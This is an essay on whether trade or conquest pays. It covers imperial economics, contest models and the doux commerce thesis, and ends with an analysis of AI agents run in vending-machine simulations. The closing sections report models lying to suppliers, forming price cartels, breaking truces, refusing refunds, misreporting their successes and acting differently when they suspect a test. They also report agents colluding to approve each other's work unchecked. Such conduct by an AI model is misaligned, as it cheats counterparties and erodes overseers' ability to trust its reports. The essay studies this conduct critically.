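By the late nineteenth century Britain governed about a quarter of the world's land, but it is not obvious that this made the British richer. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback examined the accounts of 482 British firms from 1860 to 1912 and found that those in the empire were usually more profitable than those elsewhere until the early 1880s, then less profitable until the early 1900s. *The Political Economy of British Imperialism* (Davis and Huttenback 1982) adds that returns in the empire would have been lower without large British subsidies.

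Most of the empire's cost to Britain was defence. Davis and Huttenback calculated that each British resident would have saved £0.63 a year if Britain had spent only as much on defence as France and Germany did, according to Balachandran's (1990) review, *Imperialism*. Subsidies and cheap loans to the colonies brought the total to £0.95 a head. The middle classes paid more than their share, while upper-class investors received more in subsidies than they paid in tax. *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* (Daunton 2023) reports that Londoners made up 58.5 per cent of shareholders in the imperial firms that Davis and Huttenback sampled but only 20.8 per cent of those in domestic firms. *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (Davis and Huttenback 1987) therefore describes the empire mainly as a way of moving income from middle-class taxpayers to elites.

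Suppose, for example, that a colony costs taxpayers £10 million a year to hold and earns investors £6 million a year in profit. The country as a whole loses £4 million a year. But if ten million taxpayers share the cost and a thousand investors share the profit, each taxpayer pays £1 and each investor receives £6,000. The investors have a strong reason to want to keep the colony, and few taxpayers will go to much trouble over £1. The political writer Michael Parenti made the same point about American foreign policy, arguing that investors can rationally want the public to spend three dollars to protect one dollar of theirs (quoted in the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Do empires make economic sense?*).

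This sum leaves out the people of the colony, who can lose far more than anyone gains. King Leopold II of Belgium took rubber from the Congo by starving, killing and enslaving its people. McCloskey argues that this did nothing for ordinary Belgians, but it paid for the king's castles.

Historians have criticised Davis and Huttenback's figures. Avner Offer, in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, disputed how they calculated returns from company accounts, and found that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Balachandran objected that nobody can calculate what an empire cost without deciding what Europe and the colonies would have been like without it, including whether Britain needed the empire for its own defence. O'Brien, in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, nonetheless agreed with Davis and Huttenback, judging that spending on the empire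 was neither necessary nor sufficient for Britain's growth.

Daunton thinks it is too simple to say that London investors lived off everyone else. Northern cotton manufacturers had enough votes to get India's import duties on their cloth reduced in 1862 and abolished in 1882. India also paid for the British troops stationed there, and for Indian troops whom Britain sent to fight in China and Ethiopia. It is therefore uncertain how much Britain lost overall, or whether it lost at all. There is much better evidence that some people did very well while others paid, but this does not show that the winners drove the policy. Davis and Huttenback looked for a link between the financial interests of members of Parliament and their votes on the empire, and found nothing definite.

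The private figure is the one that matters for the argument that trade beats conquest, because whoever decides to attack will weigh their own gains and losses. The British record suggests that conquest is most tempting to those who can make others pay for it. An AI that could use a company's servers or a government's army, and leave the owner with the losses, would be in much the same position as the imperial investors, while one that had to pay for its own war would lack that temptation. The comparison applies most to AIs of roughly human ability, which would still depend on other people's resources.

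### How billionaires got rich

The largest modern fortunes provide another test, though the studies measure political favour and not force. Sutirtha Bagchi and Jan Svejnar, in *Does wealth inequality matter for growth?* (2015), used news reports to trace the origins of fortunes on *Forbes* magazine's billionaire lists between 1987 and 2002. They counted a fortune as politically connected only if its owner would probably not have become a billionaire without government help; benefiting from business-friendly laws was not enough. Such fortunes were rare in Britain and the United States and common in countries such as Indonesia, where President Suharto's relatives and friends received monopolies and licences. Countries with more politically connected wealth grew more slowly, while other billionaires' wealth had no clear effect on growth.

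Newer estimates vary with what they count. *The Economist* adds up billionaire wealth in industries that depend heavily on government, such as mining, construction and defence. In 2023 it put the total at about 3 per cent of world output, up from 1 per cent twenty-five years earlier. In Russia the figure was 19 per cent of national output. The charity Oxfam, in *Takers Not Makers* (2025), attributed 60 per cent of billionaire wealth to inheritance, monopoly or cronyism. Inheritance made up 36 of those 60 percentage points, and cronyism only 6. Inheriting wealth or overcharging customers as a monopolist need not involve force.

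These figures suggest that few of today's listed billionaires, at least in rich democracies, owe their fortunes to anything close to predation. But *Forbes* leaves out monarchs and dictators whose wealth comes from their position, the group in which one would most expect to find predation. This excludes people like Suharto, who Transparency International estimates embezzled between $15 billion and $35 billion.

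### Peaceful fortunes on seized land

Inheritance also hides how a fortune began. The Duke of Westminster's family, the Grosvenors, own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Henry VIII acquired the land from Westminster Abbey in 1536, in an exchange the monks could not refuse. Another family later bought it, and a Grosvenor married their heiress in 1677. The Grosvenors developed the estate and have lived on its rents ever since, without needing to use force themselves.

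The English countryside has a similar history on a larger scale. O'Brien (2006), in *Provincializing the First Industrial Revolution*, writes that the great landowners built up their estates "by way of predation and inheritance, as well as purchase". He traces their property rights partly to conquest and to the violent seizure of church and common land. He also thinks these large estates helped make English farming more productive and released workers for industry. Farrell and colleagues (2021) calculated that Indigenous peoples in the United States had lost almost 99 per cent of the land they once held. Many of the settlers who later farmed this land worked hard and sold their crops to willing buyers.

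The claim that people mostly grew rich peacefully is accurate for the growth of the past two centuries, nearly all of which came from producing more. It is much less accurate about who owned the land when that growth began, or about the people who did best in Rome, Jamaica or the Congo. Production and seizure also sometimes went together. A field or a city block was worth far more to the family that had taken it once courts protected their title and peaceful tenants paid rent, so the prospect of secure trade afterwards could make a single act of conquest more attractive.

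## When seizing pays better than producing

Norman barons, Jamaican planters and Lancashire mill owners grew rich by very different means. Economists have a theory of why a party chooses one means over another. They use the term appropriation for the effort people spend on taking goods or stopping others from taking them. In their theory, each party divides its resources between appropriation and production, and puts more into whichever brings the better return.

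Economists came to this idea late. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo built the first model of the choice between producing and seizing in 1954, but hardly anyone took it up for decades. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas, two economists in California, then did much to turn it into a field of research. In his 1993 lecture *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that "crime", "war" and "politics" were missing from the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, a standard textbook of the early twentieth century. He contrasted a rule he named after the economist Ronald Coase, that people never pass up a chance to gain by exchange, with one he named after Machiavelli, that they never pass up a chance to gain at someone else's expense.

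Barnett's case for peaceful AI relies on the first rule. How much the second rule weakens that case depends on the losses a fight would cause and who would win.

### How effort turns into victory

The models need a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning, which economists call a contest success function. If f1 and f2 are the efforts of the two sides, the usual version gives side 1 a chance of

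p1 = f1^m / (f1^m + f2^m)

and leaves the rest to side 2. The same number can stand for the share of the prize that side 1 gets if the two sides divide it.

The exponent m measures the decisiveness of fighting, or how much an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent wins two times in three if m is 1, four times in five if m is 2, and sixteen times in seventeen if m is 4. As m grows without limit, the side that puts in more effort becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the classic equations of military combat assume this. He meant the formula to cover battles, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns, so "effort" can mean soldiers, lawyers or leaflets.

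Nobody knows the value of m for most real conflicts. As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas had found no attempt to estimate such a formula from data. The values below are only illustrations.

### A worked example

Suppose a strong side has 350 units of resources and a weak side has 50. Each unit a side does not spend on arms becomes one unit of output, and the fight then divides their combined output between them. Each side chooses the amount of arms that leaves it with the most, given what the other is doing. If property is secure, usually because the law protects it, neither side arms and they keep 350 and 50.

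Without that security, and with m equal to 1, the weak side does best to spend all 50 on arms. Producing one more unit instead would gain it only 0.35, because the unit would go into a common pool from which it gets about a third. Its last unit of arms gains it about 1.2 by winning it a larger share of everything the strong side makes. The strong side then maximizes f1/(f1 + 50) × (350 − f1) by setting f1 to about 91. Output falls from 400 to about 259, of which the strong side gets 65 per cent, or 167, and the weak side gets 91.

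| Situation | Strong side's arms | Weak side's arms | Total output | Strong side ends with | Weak side ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure property | 0 | 0 | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| Fight, m = 1 | 91 | 50 | 259 | 167 | 91 |
| Fight, m = 2 | 100 | 50 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Fight, m = 4 | 90 | 50 | 260 | 237 | 22.5 |
| Weak side cannot arm | almost 0 | 0 | almost 400 | almost 400 | almost 0 |

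*The model is the one that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe; the resources and values of m are invented.*

The strong side wins most of the prize in all three fights but still ends up far below 350. Higher decisiveness helps it, but never enough to reach 350. Once the weak side has put its 50 units into arms, total output cannot exceed 350, and the strong side's own arms reduce it further. So as long as the weak side resists with everything it has, the strong side would rather have secure property, however good its weapons are.

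The last row reverses that preference. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out, a tiny quantity of arms is enough to take everything from an unarmed opponent, so the strong side ends up with nearly 400, compared with 350 under secure property. It respected the weak side's property because overcoming resistance would have used up too many resources, and here there is no resistance to overcome.

To work out how much resistance is enough, suppose the weak side can spend at most c units on arms and produces with the rest. When m is 1, the most the strong side can get by fighting is (20 − √c)², where 20 is the square root of the total of 400. If c is 4, this is 324, and the strong side still does better under secure property. If c is 1, it is 361, and seizing is better. The tipping point is about 1.7 units, or 3 per cent of what the weak side owns. When m is 4, it rises to nearly 12 units, almost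 a quarter of what the weak side owns. A small ability to fight back can therefore protect the weak side when fighting is indecisive, but it needs much more when fighting is decisive.

Hirshleifer thought the total loss in the last row was partly an artefact of the formula. The formula depends on the ratio of the two efforts, so a side with no arms loses everything to an opponent with any at all. His alternative depends on the difference between the efforts: p1 = 1/(1 + e^(k(f2 − f1))), where k has much the same role as m. Under this formula a side that surrenders keeps something, which seems realistic, because even an unopposed conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on fighting, while the second surrenders without spending anything and still keeps about 7 per cent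 of the prize.

The two formulas also have different implications for peace. With the ratio formula, two unarmed parties cannot stay unarmed, since the first to pick up a single weapon would go from half the prize to all of it. With the difference formula, one weapon increases a party's share only slightly, so both may find it not worth buying. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit open battlefields where both sides are well informed and the attacker never tires, and the difference formula to fit places with refuges, poor information and weary victors. Refuges and fatigue make seizure less complete, but a share as small as 7 per cent is too little protection for the victim to matter to the argument about AI.

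### Settling without respecting property

Most disputes end without a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give several reasons adversaries prefer to settle, including the destruction fighting causes and their own dislike of risk. But the parties bargain knowing what would happen if the talks failed, so arms still affect the terms of a settlement.

If a battle would also destroy a fifth of the output in the row with m = 4, the two sides could expect about 190 and 18 from fighting. Dividing the output in the same proportions without a battle would give them 237 and 22.5. Both prefer the settlement, although the weak side still gets less than half of the 50 it would have had under secure property.

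This limits what Barnett can conclude from the point that war is wasteful and that rational parties can usually find something better. A robber and his victim also do better if the victim hands over his wallet than if the robber shoots him. The waste of war gives a powerful AI a reason to avoid fighting, but it could do that by extorting people, which is also predation. To show that the AI would leave people's property alone, Barnett needs to show that people could refuse its terms and that their refusal would cause it losses it would want to avoid.

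### The paradox of power

With m = 1, the strong side starts with seven times as much as the weak side and ends with less than twice as much. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The weak side gives up little by fighting, because it would not have produced much anyway, and it can win a share of its opponent's much larger output. So it puts more of its resources into the fight.

If the two sides start closer together, the gap can vanish. Suppose they have 250 and 150. Each puts 100 into arms, total output is 200, and each ends with 100. Both are poorer than they would be under secure property, and the richer side has lost its whole advantage. Hirshleifer called this the strong form of the paradox; in his weak form, the gap only narrows.

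Being more productive can also be a disadvantage. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, and one makes four units of output from each unit it doesn't put into arms, while the other makes one. With secure property, they would end up with 400 and 100 units of output. If they fight with m = 1, the productive side arms less, because it gives up four units of output for each unit it puts into arms. It puts in about 42 units and ends up with about 83 units of output, while its opponent puts in about 83 and ends up with about 167.

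Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side increases its relative advantage once fighting is decisive enough. In the example where the sides start with 350 and 50, this happens when m, the decisiveness of fighting, passes about 3. At m = 4, the richer side ends up more than ten times as rich as the poorer one. The poorer side is better off in absolute terms without secure property only when m is below 2. In that range, the poorer side has the motive to break the peace, and the richer side has the motive to pay for police.

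The same three economists had tested the model in the laboratory, in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith 1998). They ran 24 experiments with 279 people, who faced the model's choice between production and conflict over many rounds. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one each round. The experiments tested two competing predictions. One was that each player would do what was best for them given what the other did, as in the calculations above. The other was that the players would cooperate, fight less and earn more as a group.

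The prediction based on self-interest was much more accurate, and the results broadly supported the paradox of power. Players were a little more cooperative than predicted, especially those who kept the same partner, and they had become more cooperative by the sixteenth round. Durham and colleagues think the players may have been learning to cooperate. The experiment is decent evidence that people facing these payoffs act on them, but weaker evidence about war or crime, where people risk more than a modest payment and the formula for who wins may be quite different.

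In later experiments, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues let defeated players destroy resources before the winner could take them, which gave players a way to resist even after losing. In single encounters, this option could reduce the effort players put into fighting and leave the group with more overall. When the same people met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often only after heavy early fighting and costly signals that players wanted peace.

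### What conflict costs

The worked example loses more than a third of its output in every fight, and real conflicts can be costly on the same scale. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, revised April 2026) compares the costs of conflict with those that economists usually study. Taxation discourages worthwhile work and trade, which wastes an estimated 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. The estimates for trade barriers are 0.01 to 0.2 per cent. Conflict cost an average of 8 per cent of long-run consumption in a large sample of countries over thirty years, though typically less in rich countries and about half of consumption in many poor ones.

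The estimates are not quite comparable, because those for tax come from the American income tax, whereas the one for conflict is an average over countries that include some ruined by war. In a rich country at peace the gap must be much smaller. Even there, preparing for conflict is expensive. The world spent about 2.3 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2023, and California spent almost two-thirds as much on its prison system as on higher education.

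Some of the better evidence comes from places where violence suddenly increased. A civil war reduces a country's GDP by about 20 per cent over the ten years after it begins, relative to similar countries without one. After the mafia expanded into two regions of southern Italy in the 1970s, their output per head ended up 16 per cent below a comparison group built from other regions, mainly because private investment fell. Skaperdas (2003) adds that appropriation never disappears, and that people in modern states pursue it through politics and the courts instead of on the battlefield.

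These figures are strong evidence that conflict is bad for a society as a whole, but they do not show that the people who start it are making a mistake. A mafia boss in Apulia bore very little of that 16 per cent, just as investors in the British Empire left most of its defence costs to other taxpayers.

### Where talent goes

Conquering Gaul offered Julius Caesar more money and far more honour than the grain trade would have. Baumol built a theory on such choices in his 1990 article *Entrepreneurship*. Enterprising people look for ways to gain wealth, power and prestige, and only some of those ways produce anything. Baumol argued that societies differ somewhat in how many such people they have, but much more in how much those people contribute. He attributed this to the rewards each society offers for innovation, war, organised crime and rent-seeking, which means getting income through political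 favour or legal manoeuvre without producing more. He concluded that governments can redirect enterprise more easily than they can create it.

Baumol took his evidence from ancient Rome, early China and medieval and Renaissance Europe. In a later book, he writes that both Rome and China regarded commerce and most productive work as disgraceful (quoted in Cafe Hayek, 2026). Romans left such work to freed slaves and their sons, who tried to save enough to quit. In medieval Europe, younger sons of the nobility stood to inherit little, and war was one of the few respectable ways to become rich.

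These cases fit the theory, but Baumol chose them, and societies such as Rome and China differ in many ways besides their rewards. Prices are a better test, because they can change while the people and institutions stay much the same. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a study of Colombia by the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas. Between 1998 and 2005 the price of oil rose by 137 per cent, which increased paramilitary attacks by an extra 14 per cent in the average oil-producing district. Oil had become more valuable, so armed groups put more effort into taking it.

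Whether people choose to steal also depends on what honest work pays. The economist Herschel Grossman showed in 1995 that when the poor earn little compared with what they could get by theft, property owners may gain by subsidising their wages, because the subsidy costs the owners less than the thefts it prevents. Barnett's proposal to let AIs earn and own money applies similar reasoning to AI agents. It faces the same difficulty when wages are very low, because theft can then pay better than work.

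### What AI agents would change

First, AI agents might change how much output is given up to fight. In the model, each unit of arms means one less unit of output. A person who joins an army stops farming, and a clerk needs months of training to become a soldier. An AI agent that does bookkeeping on a rented server might be able to start breaking into other servers within minutes, giving up only what the bookkeeping would have earned. If AI wages fall as far as Finnveden expects, those lost earnings would be very small. AI agents also need not share Roman views about what is disgraceful, so a society could not count on prestige to steer them toward or away from honest work.

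Free-riding makes it harder for groups of people to fight. Everyone on the winning side shares in the victory, so each member would rather let others do the fighting. In one of Hirshleifer's models, which treats each side as a single actor, a stable mixture of fighting and production breaks down once m is above 1. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that the mixture can survive at higher values of m if each side consists of separate people who are tempted to free-ride. Copies of one AI that all wanted the same outcome would have no reason to free-ride, so the single-actor model would describe them better.

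Decisiveness is harder to predict. An attack on software that works against one computer may work against a million identical ones, in which case a small advantage would matter a great deal. Offline backups and scattered, dissimilar machines would make it matter less, as refuges do in Hirshleifer's alternative formula. Decisiveness also matters over time, because winners can use what they seize to win again. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concluded that one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

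AI agents might also weigh the losses from fighting differently than people do. A soldier risks death, but an AI with copies elsewhere might lose only a server and an hour's work, and so accept fights that no person would. However, if one copy attacks someone, its developer may switch off every copy of that model, which adds to the risk of deactivation that Barnett expects to restrain AIs of roughly human ability.

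People's ability to resist may matter most, and the two cases differ sharply in this respect. AIs of roughly human ability would start out owning little or nothing. That makes them the poor side in the model, which has the most to gain from a fight if decisiveness is low. But the weak side in the example can spend all of its resources on arms without anyone's permission. AIs cannot do that while people can cut off their electricity, take back their servers or call the police. In this situation, people's ability to resist is well above the level at which an attack would benefit the AIs.

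Later AIs might run the power stations, the factories and most of the weapons, while people live on savings and public income, as Barnett expects. People could then own a great deal but be able to defend very little of it. In the model, owning more puts them at greater risk of attack. With m = 1, the strong side can get (20 − √c)² by fighting, where c is the most that people can spend on arms. That amount doesn't depend on how the 400 units were divided at the start, so the strong side gains more from an attack if it owned less beforehand. If people own 50 of the 400 units, they can deter an attack by being able to spend 1.7 units on arms, but if they own half, they need to be able to spend about 34.

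## Whether commerce makes people gentler

The contest models assume that each side will always want as much as it can get. Supporters of the eighteenth-century thesis of *doux commerce* instead expected trade to change what people want, so that those who grew up among shops and contracts would come to find robbery distasteful as well as unprofitable.

Montesquieu gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), where he called it almost a general rule that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". He also claimed that two nations that trade come to need each other. That claim is about what they would lose in a war, and it could be true even if trade did not make their people gentler in character.

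Montesquieu's claim was fairly modest. He thought that commerce polished barbarous manners but corrupted pure ones. He also thought it gave people a sense of exact justice, so a merchant would pay his debts and not steal. But he contrasted this justice with the generosity that leads people to neglect their own interests, and he complained that people in very commercial countries charge money for the smallest acts of humanity.

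Writers of the time said little about how trade would improve people. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found the most detailed account in a merchants' manual by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. According to Ricard, a merchant learns to be honest, prudent and polite because he cannot succeed otherwise. Ricard evidently cared little whether this virtue was real, since he wrote that the merchant "flees vice, or at least his demeanor exhibits decency", to avoid a scandal that would damage his credit.

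### Restraint and character

In an earlier book, *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), Hirschman explained why people came to expect the love of money to improve behaviour. Seventeenth-century writers had lost hope that religion or moral teaching would restrain princes and nobles who wanted glory. They looked instead for a passion that could restrain the others, and chose the desire for gain because it seemed steady, predictable and fairly harmless. Montesquieu thought people fortunate when their passions tempt them to be wicked but it is in their interest not to be.

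A man who refrains from wickedness only because it is against his interest is still wicked. Cohen (2020), in *Generalized trust in Taiwan and (as evidence for) Hirschman's doux commerce thesis*, therefore splits the thesis into two claims. The first, which he calls the countervailing forces thesis, is that interest holds people's worse impulses in check. The second, *doux commerce* narrowly understood, is that dealing with others improves the people themselves.

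Barnett's argument about AI is a version of the first thesis, and requires only that an agent can work out what is in its interest. The second thesis requires that trade can change an agent's character. The second would also be more valuable if true, because a shopper who has come to dislike stealing will pay even when there is no guard.

### The rival views

By the nineteenth century most social critics thought the opposite. Hirschman calls their view the self-destruction thesis, and the economist Fred Hirsch gave its clearest modern version in 1976. Hirsch argued that markets depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which people inherited from older and more religious societies. He thought the pursuit of private advantage gradually erodes these virtues without replacing them.

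Other critics complained that commerce was too weak to change much. Merchants in many countries deferred to the landed aristocracy, copied its manners and left its power intact. Hirschman observed that the camps almost never replied to one another. He thought they could all be partly right, since a market might weaken some moral habits while strengthening others.

Hirschman was less careful about the eighteenth century, when he says the conventional wisdom was that commerce made people gentler and Rousseau was unusual in disagreeing. The historian Anoush Terjanian, in *Commerce and Its Discontents in Eighteenth-Century French Political Thought* (2013), found that writers were much more ambivalent. Those who praised trade in general also had to deal with slavery, piracy and the monopolies of the great trading companies. Hirschman himself notes that Europe's commercial expansion was often violent,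 mostly toward people in Africa, Asia and America. A merchant in Bristol, for example, could deal scrupulously with his creditors while owning a share in a slave ship.

In his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke suggested that commerce and manufacture were effects that economists had mistaken for first causes. On his account, chivalry and the church had given Europe its manners, and trade had grown up under their protection. If Burke was right, gentle manners and busy markets would still occur together, but more trade would not make anyone gentler. Most of the evidence since then shows that the two occur together, but not that trade causes the gentleness.

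### Evidence from villages, folklore and ports

The best-known evidence is *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), for which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 populations play games for real money. The populations included foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. In the simplest game, one player received about a day's wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous person from the same community. The researchers measured market integration by the share of its calories that a household bought. The Hadza of Tanzania, who bought almost none of their food, gave an average of about a quarter of the money, while Americans in rural Missouri, who bought all their food, gave nearly half.

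Members of world religions also gave more. The statistical model predicts that someone who bought all their food and belonged to a world religion would give about 23 percentage points more than someone who did neither. This large difference is evidence against the idea that markets make everyone greedy. But the fifteen populations differ in many other ways, and the study cannot rule out Burke's explanation.

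Two later studies tried to narrow the possibilities. In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the Harvard economist Benjamin Enke used the recorded folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that had money and traded with other communities told more stories about trust, helpfulness, guilt and moral duties to people in general. The pattern also held when he compared neighbouring groups, and when he used distance from old trade routes to predict which groups would have markets. Gentle manners are unlikely to have determined where those routes ran, so this is some evidence against Burke. However, stories are a more reliable guide to what people admired than to what they did.

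Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco's *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023) instead compared people within the same villages. It studied 543 people in 13 Greenlandic settlements, where some residents live largely by hunting and fishing for their own use while their neighbours earn wages. Participants played a game in which they could secretly break a rule to gain money at someone else's expense. Those who took part in the market cheated anonymous strangers less. They also treated strangers and fellow villagers about equally, while the others cheated fellow villagers less than strangers. This design removes many differences between places, but jobs weren't randomly assigned, and honest people may be more likely to get and keep paid work.

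Cohen also finds more trust in outsiders in Taiwan than in mainland China. In surveys from the early 2010s, 41.6 per cent of Taiwanese said they trusted people of another nationality, compared with 8.8 per cent of mainland Chinese and 70.3 per cent of Swedes. He credits Taiwan's export trade. Small and medium-sized firms handled at least two-thirds of the island's exports in the 1970s and 1980s, so a great many Taiwanese dealt with foreigners themselves. He argues against four other explanations, including better government, which fits badly with Taiwan's nearly four decades of martial law. This is the weakest of these studies, because it compares two places whose histories diverged in almost every respect after 1949.

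Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013) compares riots between Hindus and Muslims in towns that had been medieval ports and in otherwise similar towns. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had access to Indian Ocean trade routes that Hindus could not easily copy or take over, so in port towns each community profited from the other. Although the ports were more religiously mixed, they were about five times less prone to riots between 1850 and 1950, and still only half as prone from 1950 to 1995. To check that trade had not simply gone to places that were already tolerant, Jha used the positions of medieval natural harbours, many of which later silted up.

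The effect lasted for more than two centuries after Europeans ended Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade, so the incentive alone cannot explain it. Jha attributes much of it to local institutions that had developed around the trade, such as organisations in which both communities did business. His study is therefore good evidence that commerce can lead to lasting peace, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing people's characters. The effect also depended heavily on the kind of trade. Jha would not expect the same tolerance where Hindus and Muslims competed by doing the same work.

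### Mice and money

Laboratory experiments can establish the direction of cause, but only for short-term effects. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered German students money in return for the death of a mouse. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them and would gas them unless a participant gave up the money. When people decided alone, 46 per cent accepted €10. Other participants bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was 76 per cent.

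Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. A seller shares the blame with a buyer, sees others doing the same and may reason that someone else will make the deal anyway. But the market traders in their experiment had also played many rounds, while the people who decided alone had chosen only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether the market or the repetition was responsible. They reproduced the original gap between the two groups, then let people who were not in a market decide repeatedly as well. Those people's moral standards also fell, and the researchers concluded that repetition explained the erosion.

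A much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), tested the effects of competition in general. Christoph Huber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design an experiment, and ran all of them with a total of about 18,000 participants. Competition made people behave slightly less morally on average, but the effect varied a good deal with the experiment's design.

These results are compatible with those from Greenland and the Indian ports, because the experiments test how people respond to the temptation of a single deal, while *doux commerce* is a claim about how years of trading change people. Overall, the evidence suggests that people in market societies treat strangers somewhat more fairly, partly because of the markets. It does not suggest that the effect is strong enough to stop someone who has a lot to gain by force.

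### What could soften an AI agent

For people, the mechanism works through upbringing, habit and sympathy. A child learns early what a fair price is, a shopkeeper spends years being polite, and both find it unpleasant to see a customer cry. An AI model gets its dispositions mainly from training. After that, its developer usually leaves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, in which case even a year of selling would not change the model itself.

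An agent can still pick up something like a habit through its memory, the notes and records it consults as it works. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without checking it often kept doing so after the reward stopped. Wiping their memory ended the collusion every time. If gentle habits work the same way, an operator could quickly delete them by wiping the agent's memory.

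Personal contact may also be scarce in AI markets. Hirschman points out that economists' ideal market, with its countless anonymous buyers and sellers, gives traders no reason to get to know each other. Trade builds ties only where people haggle, complain and come back. The fast agent markets that Tomašev and colleagues describe could be closer to this ideal than any street market, and so offer less of the personal contact that may have made Ricard's merchant polite.

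That leaves training as the main route, and what a model has learned there shows in how it behaves when money is at stake.

### AI agents behind the counter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has given dozens of models a simulated shop to run. The first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), mainly tested whether a model could keep a vending machine going at all. Every model had runs that failed, sometimes because it forgot its orders. The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, covers one simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final account balance. In the "Arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to one another. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance.

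By early 2026 the models were competent enough to profit from misconduct. According to Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it was a loyal and exclusive customer, and got a 40 per cent discount. It also listed its failure to pay refunds among its successes of the year. Futurism reports that it organised a price cartel, sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety report that the model was more willing than earlier ones to deceive other participants when told to pursue one narrow goal.

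Later models showed no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. In one run, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation.

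Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, while its GPT competitor broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's price list.

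| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined cartels, paid very few refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
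| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

*Balances are averages of six solo runs, from Andon Labs. Some of the conduct comes from the Arena games.*

The most honest model in the table also earned the most, so honesty did not rule out success. This doesn't show that honesty caused the success, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but much of the difference was unrelated to its better behavior. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty.

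These models behaved very differently in much the same market with the same goal, which points to training as the source of the difference. A smaller Anthropic experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), is consistent with this. Claude agents traded books for the company's employees, and the choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did.

Even good conduct in these tests may not be what Montesquieu hoped for. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Ricard would have accepted either reason, but the difference matters if the agent is later used where nobody can punish it.

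The models often suspect that the shop is not real, which makes their behavior harder to interpret. An agent may cheat customers more freely if it believes they are imaginary, and less if it believes examiners are watching. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 spent its year wondering whether it was being tested. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

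In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office, and it was much softer with real customers than the models in the simulations were with theirs. Staff talked it into discounts and free gifts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it lost money. Because it was an older model with different instructions, comparing it with the simulations cannot show what market pressure does.

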